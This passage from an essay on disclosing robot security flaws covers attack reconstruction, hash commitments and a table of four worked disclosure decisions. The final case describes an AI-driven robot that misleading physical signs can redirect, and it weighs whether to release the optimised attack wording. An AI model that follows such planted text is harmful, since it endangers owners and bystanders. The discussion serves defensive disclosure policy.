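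The outside laboratory should buy its own robot, to rule out a fault or modification in the researcher's unit. It should also try to rebuild the attack from the public paper before seeing the withheld material. If it succeeds in an afternoon, the paper reveals nearly everything and withholding the rest protects few people. AI makes this attempt to rebuild the attack essential. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work in which AI systems reproduced exploits for published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. Robot hardware would raise the cost, but a researcher can no longer assume that an attacker without the code has much work left to do.

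A researcher can also prove that she has a finding without revealing it, by publishing a cryptographic hash, as Verdult and colleagues did with their paper on car keys. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or construct a different document that produces the same string. When the researcher later publishes the document, anyone can hash it and confirm that it matches the string she published earlier. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published hashes of documents about unpatched flaws and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

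Publishing a hash does not prove that a robot is vulnerable because, as Carlini and colleagues note, the hashed files could be empty. A hash can also reveal a short secret. If the document contains only an eight-digit password, there are 100 million possibilities, and a computer that tries a million a second will find the right one in under two minutes. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

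The commitment dates in Anthropic's public ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so outsiders can rely only on the day they first saw the hash. The ledger keeps withdrawn entries visible, which stops the company from quietly dropping findings that turn out to be wrong. But a hash cannot force anyone to publish. Nearly three weeks after the ledger's launch, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed. A researcher who wants to keep to an end date for withholding can give the document to a coordinator with permission to release it.

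### Four worked judgments

The table applies the six conditions to four situations. Each assumes that the researcher has already reported the flaw privately.

| | Cloud flaw, already fixed | Fleet-wide radio flaw, silent maker | Military robot, no fix | Model weakness, no known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders act without the detail? | Yes | Mostly, by switching off the radio | Yes, by changing how they use the robot | Partly; research on defences needs examples |
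| Are attackers unlikely to have it? | No longer matters | Experts may find it; most people won't | Doubtful for states, likely for smaller groups | Depends on the attack |
| Severe harm and long exposure? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model controls movement |
| Who gets access? | Everyone | Integrators and testers, through a coordinator | Operators and cleared testers | Model developers, robot makers and defence researchers |
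| When does it end? | Now | On a fixed date, or after a fix reaches most robots | When the robots retire, with yearly reviews | At a review every six months |
| Who can check? | Anyone | An outside laboratory | A cleared laboratory | Researchers with access |
| Verdict | Publish | Warn now, withhold the commands | Withhold | Publish a test, withhold the working attacks |

The researcher should explain the cloud flaw in full, leaving out only customers' data and any password that still works. The repair protects every robot at once, so she need not wait 30 days for owners to install anything. But the repair may be incomplete, as DJI's was when the company first announced it. If her own test shows that the attack still works, or if another manufacturer's cloud has the same weakness, she should withhold the detail until the affected robots are safe.

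Suppose the maker of the inspection robot, which has a radio flaw in every unit, has stopped answering. Google Project Zero publishes the technical details when a vendor declines to fix a flaw, which encourages vendors to assess reports carefully. Publishing them here would harm the robots' owners for the maker's refusal. The researcher should instead publish an advisory that names the maker, says it has not responded and explains how to switch off the radio. She can take the commands that exploit the flaw to a coordinator, as Anthropic does when a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, and set a date a year away to decide whether to release them.

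This verdict depends on how many owners could use the commands to repair their own robots. If 5% could do so immediately and no other fix is coming, publication reduces expected attacks only when it raises the attack rate on the remaining robots by less than about 5%. If half the owners would use a simple repair tool built from the exploit, the attack rate on the remaining robots could double before expected attacks rose above their original level. In that case, researchers should publish the commands with the tool.

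The case for lasting secrecy is strongest for a military robot. An army can order its units to stop using a function, so it doesn't need a public exploit to protect them. Hostile states may capture a robot and find the flaw themselves, but that would be harder for smaller armed groups. Someone outside the unit that operates the robots should review the secrecy every year, because people inside it can mistake a wish to avoid embarrassment for a security reason. If police forces or companies use the same model, they also need a warning, and a public advisory may be the only way to reach them all.

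Withholding the method would no longer be defensible if there were evidence that hostile forces already use it widely, because secrecy would then mostly keep it from allies and other manufacturers. Counting attacks also cannot settle the moral question of who is in the right. Mayoral-Vilches lists a 2022 case in which a hacker found a kill switch for a robot dog carrying a gun. A civilian facing such a robot could use the switch in self-defence, and calling that civilian an attacker would assume that the robot's owner is in the right.

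The last case is the AI model that follows misleading signs. The researcher should describe the weakness, report how often the attacks succeed and publish a harmless test, unless the test would reveal the attack. She can share the most effective attacks with developers and researchers working on defences through restricted access. Every six months, she should check whether a usable defence exists and whether others have published equivalent attacks.

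She most needs to find out whether a plainly worded sign works as well as her carefully optimised ones. If it takes thousands of computer-generated attempts to find wording that fools the robot, withholding that wording protects potential victims from a real danger. But if "deliveries this way" on a sheet of cardboard is enough, anyone who reads an honest description of the weakness will know how to carry out the attack. In that case, she should give the companies a short notice period to limit where the robot can go, and then publish everything.
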